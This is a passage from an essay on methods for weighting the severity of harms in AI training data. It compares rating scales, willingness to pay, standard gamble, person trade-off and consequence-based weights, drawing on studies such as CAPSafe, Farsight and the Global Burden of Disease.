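In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can plan household chores safely, and they separated identifying hazards from rating their severity. Fixed rules determine whether an action, such as wiping a hot stove burner, creates a hazard. Separately, two AI models rated the severity of 41 kinds of hazard from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the average ratings into four levels. The two models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94, and three human judges agreed with the order of the levels in 28 of 30 pairs. Because the severity ratings are separate from the examples, the researchers could change the ratings without relabelling any actions. The scale still has an upper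 limit, but this matters less for household hazards than it would for weapons.

Recording consequences is hard. OpenAI's contractors stopped marking answers as potentially harmful because it took too much speculation, and estimating a death toll takes even more. For *Farsight* (2024), a tool that warns developers about possible harms from their AI applications, seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of 895 harms on a four-point scale. Average agreement was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree almost as much about what will happen as about how bad it would be, asking about the two separately won't remove much noise.

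The split does make some of the noise easier to reduce, because experts can check an estimate of consequences but not a feeling that a harm deserves a 4. A toxicologist can correct a layperson's estimate of how many people a poison would kill, and an analyst can compare estimates with past accidents. Developers could also have annotators record a range of outcomes with a probability for each, which would separate likelihood from severity. But specialists cost more than crowdworkers, and a fixed list of consequences gives no weight to a harm that nobody thought to include.

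### Who sets the weights

If the weights are set separately, whoever sets them makes the value judgement instead of the annotators. A company that chose its own weights would decide how many refused questions are as bad as a small risk of mass death, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer. Experts may also have unusual values. The Global Burden of Disease study took its first large set of weights from a panel of ten health experts, who assessed 483 conditions. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, critics objected to relying on so few people, and later versions drew on more than 60,000 members of the public in many countries.

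*The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* acknowledges that measuring the burden of disease "is not a morally neutral exercise". The global study it follows weighted years of life by age and gave less weight to the future. The American report defends the study on the grounds that it made these choices visible, so that others could examine them.

That defence is fairly strong when the alternative is a rating scale, because a scale contains weights too. A developer who averages ratings from 1 to 5 makes an extreme harm count twice as much as a moderate one, usually without intending to. Publishing the weights lets people dispute specific numbers, though it doesn't make the weights fair.

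A public process would still need some way to ask people for weights, so it would have all the problems of the earlier methods. These problems are more manageable for twenty weights than for 100,000 answers, because the organisers could use large samples and long explanations, allow time for discussion, and ask about the same weight in several ways.

They would also have to decide whether a million deaths are a million times as bad as one. The formula implies that they are, but some people think the destruction of a whole society is worse than the sum of the deaths. The American public's ratings of crimes, on the other hand, rose far more slowly than the number of victims.

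People's stated weights may also differ from their reactions to actual answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset that pairs people's stated priorities for AI with their ratings of conversations. The priorities partly matched how people perceived the answers they rewarded, but on average showed almost no relation to measurable features of the text. People who vote for heavy penalties on dangerous advice might therefore still reward a chatbot that gives it. For extreme harms, that could be a reason to prefer the stated weights, since someone enjoying a helpful answer may not be thinking about the people it could harm.

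### How the methods compare

The table sets each method against the four tests, with an ordinary five-point rating for comparison.

| Method | Room at the top | Shared unit | Noise | Cost and distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Little: one death may already get a 5 | Weak without anchors | Moderate | Low cost |
| Magnitude estimation with a modulus | No limit | Partial: people may not take the modulus literally | Moderate with many raters and logarithms; scores rise slowly with deaths | Low cost |
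| Willingness to pay | Limited by income or budget | Partial: a dollar's value varies between people | Fairly high | 6–10% more time; some people may refuse to name a price |
| Standard gamble | Limited by the smallest risk on offer | Good: probabilities | High, with distortion at small probabilities | Slow; 56% found it at least a little difficult |
| Person trade-off | No limit, but many infinite answers | Good: numbers of people | Very high | Some people protest or become upset |
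| Best–worst scaling | None above a score of 1 | Good within one dataset | Low | Low cost |
| Comparison with reference cases | Up to the worst reference case | Good: deaths | Unknown for extreme harms | A few comparisons per answer |
| ResponseRank | Order only, with no target for the largest gap | Only within a group, for response times | Depends on the signal; response time did poorly on real text | No extra questions |
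| Consequences with separate weights | No limit on the number of people | Good, once someone sets the weights | High for forecasts, but experts can check them | Needs specialists and a process for setting weights |
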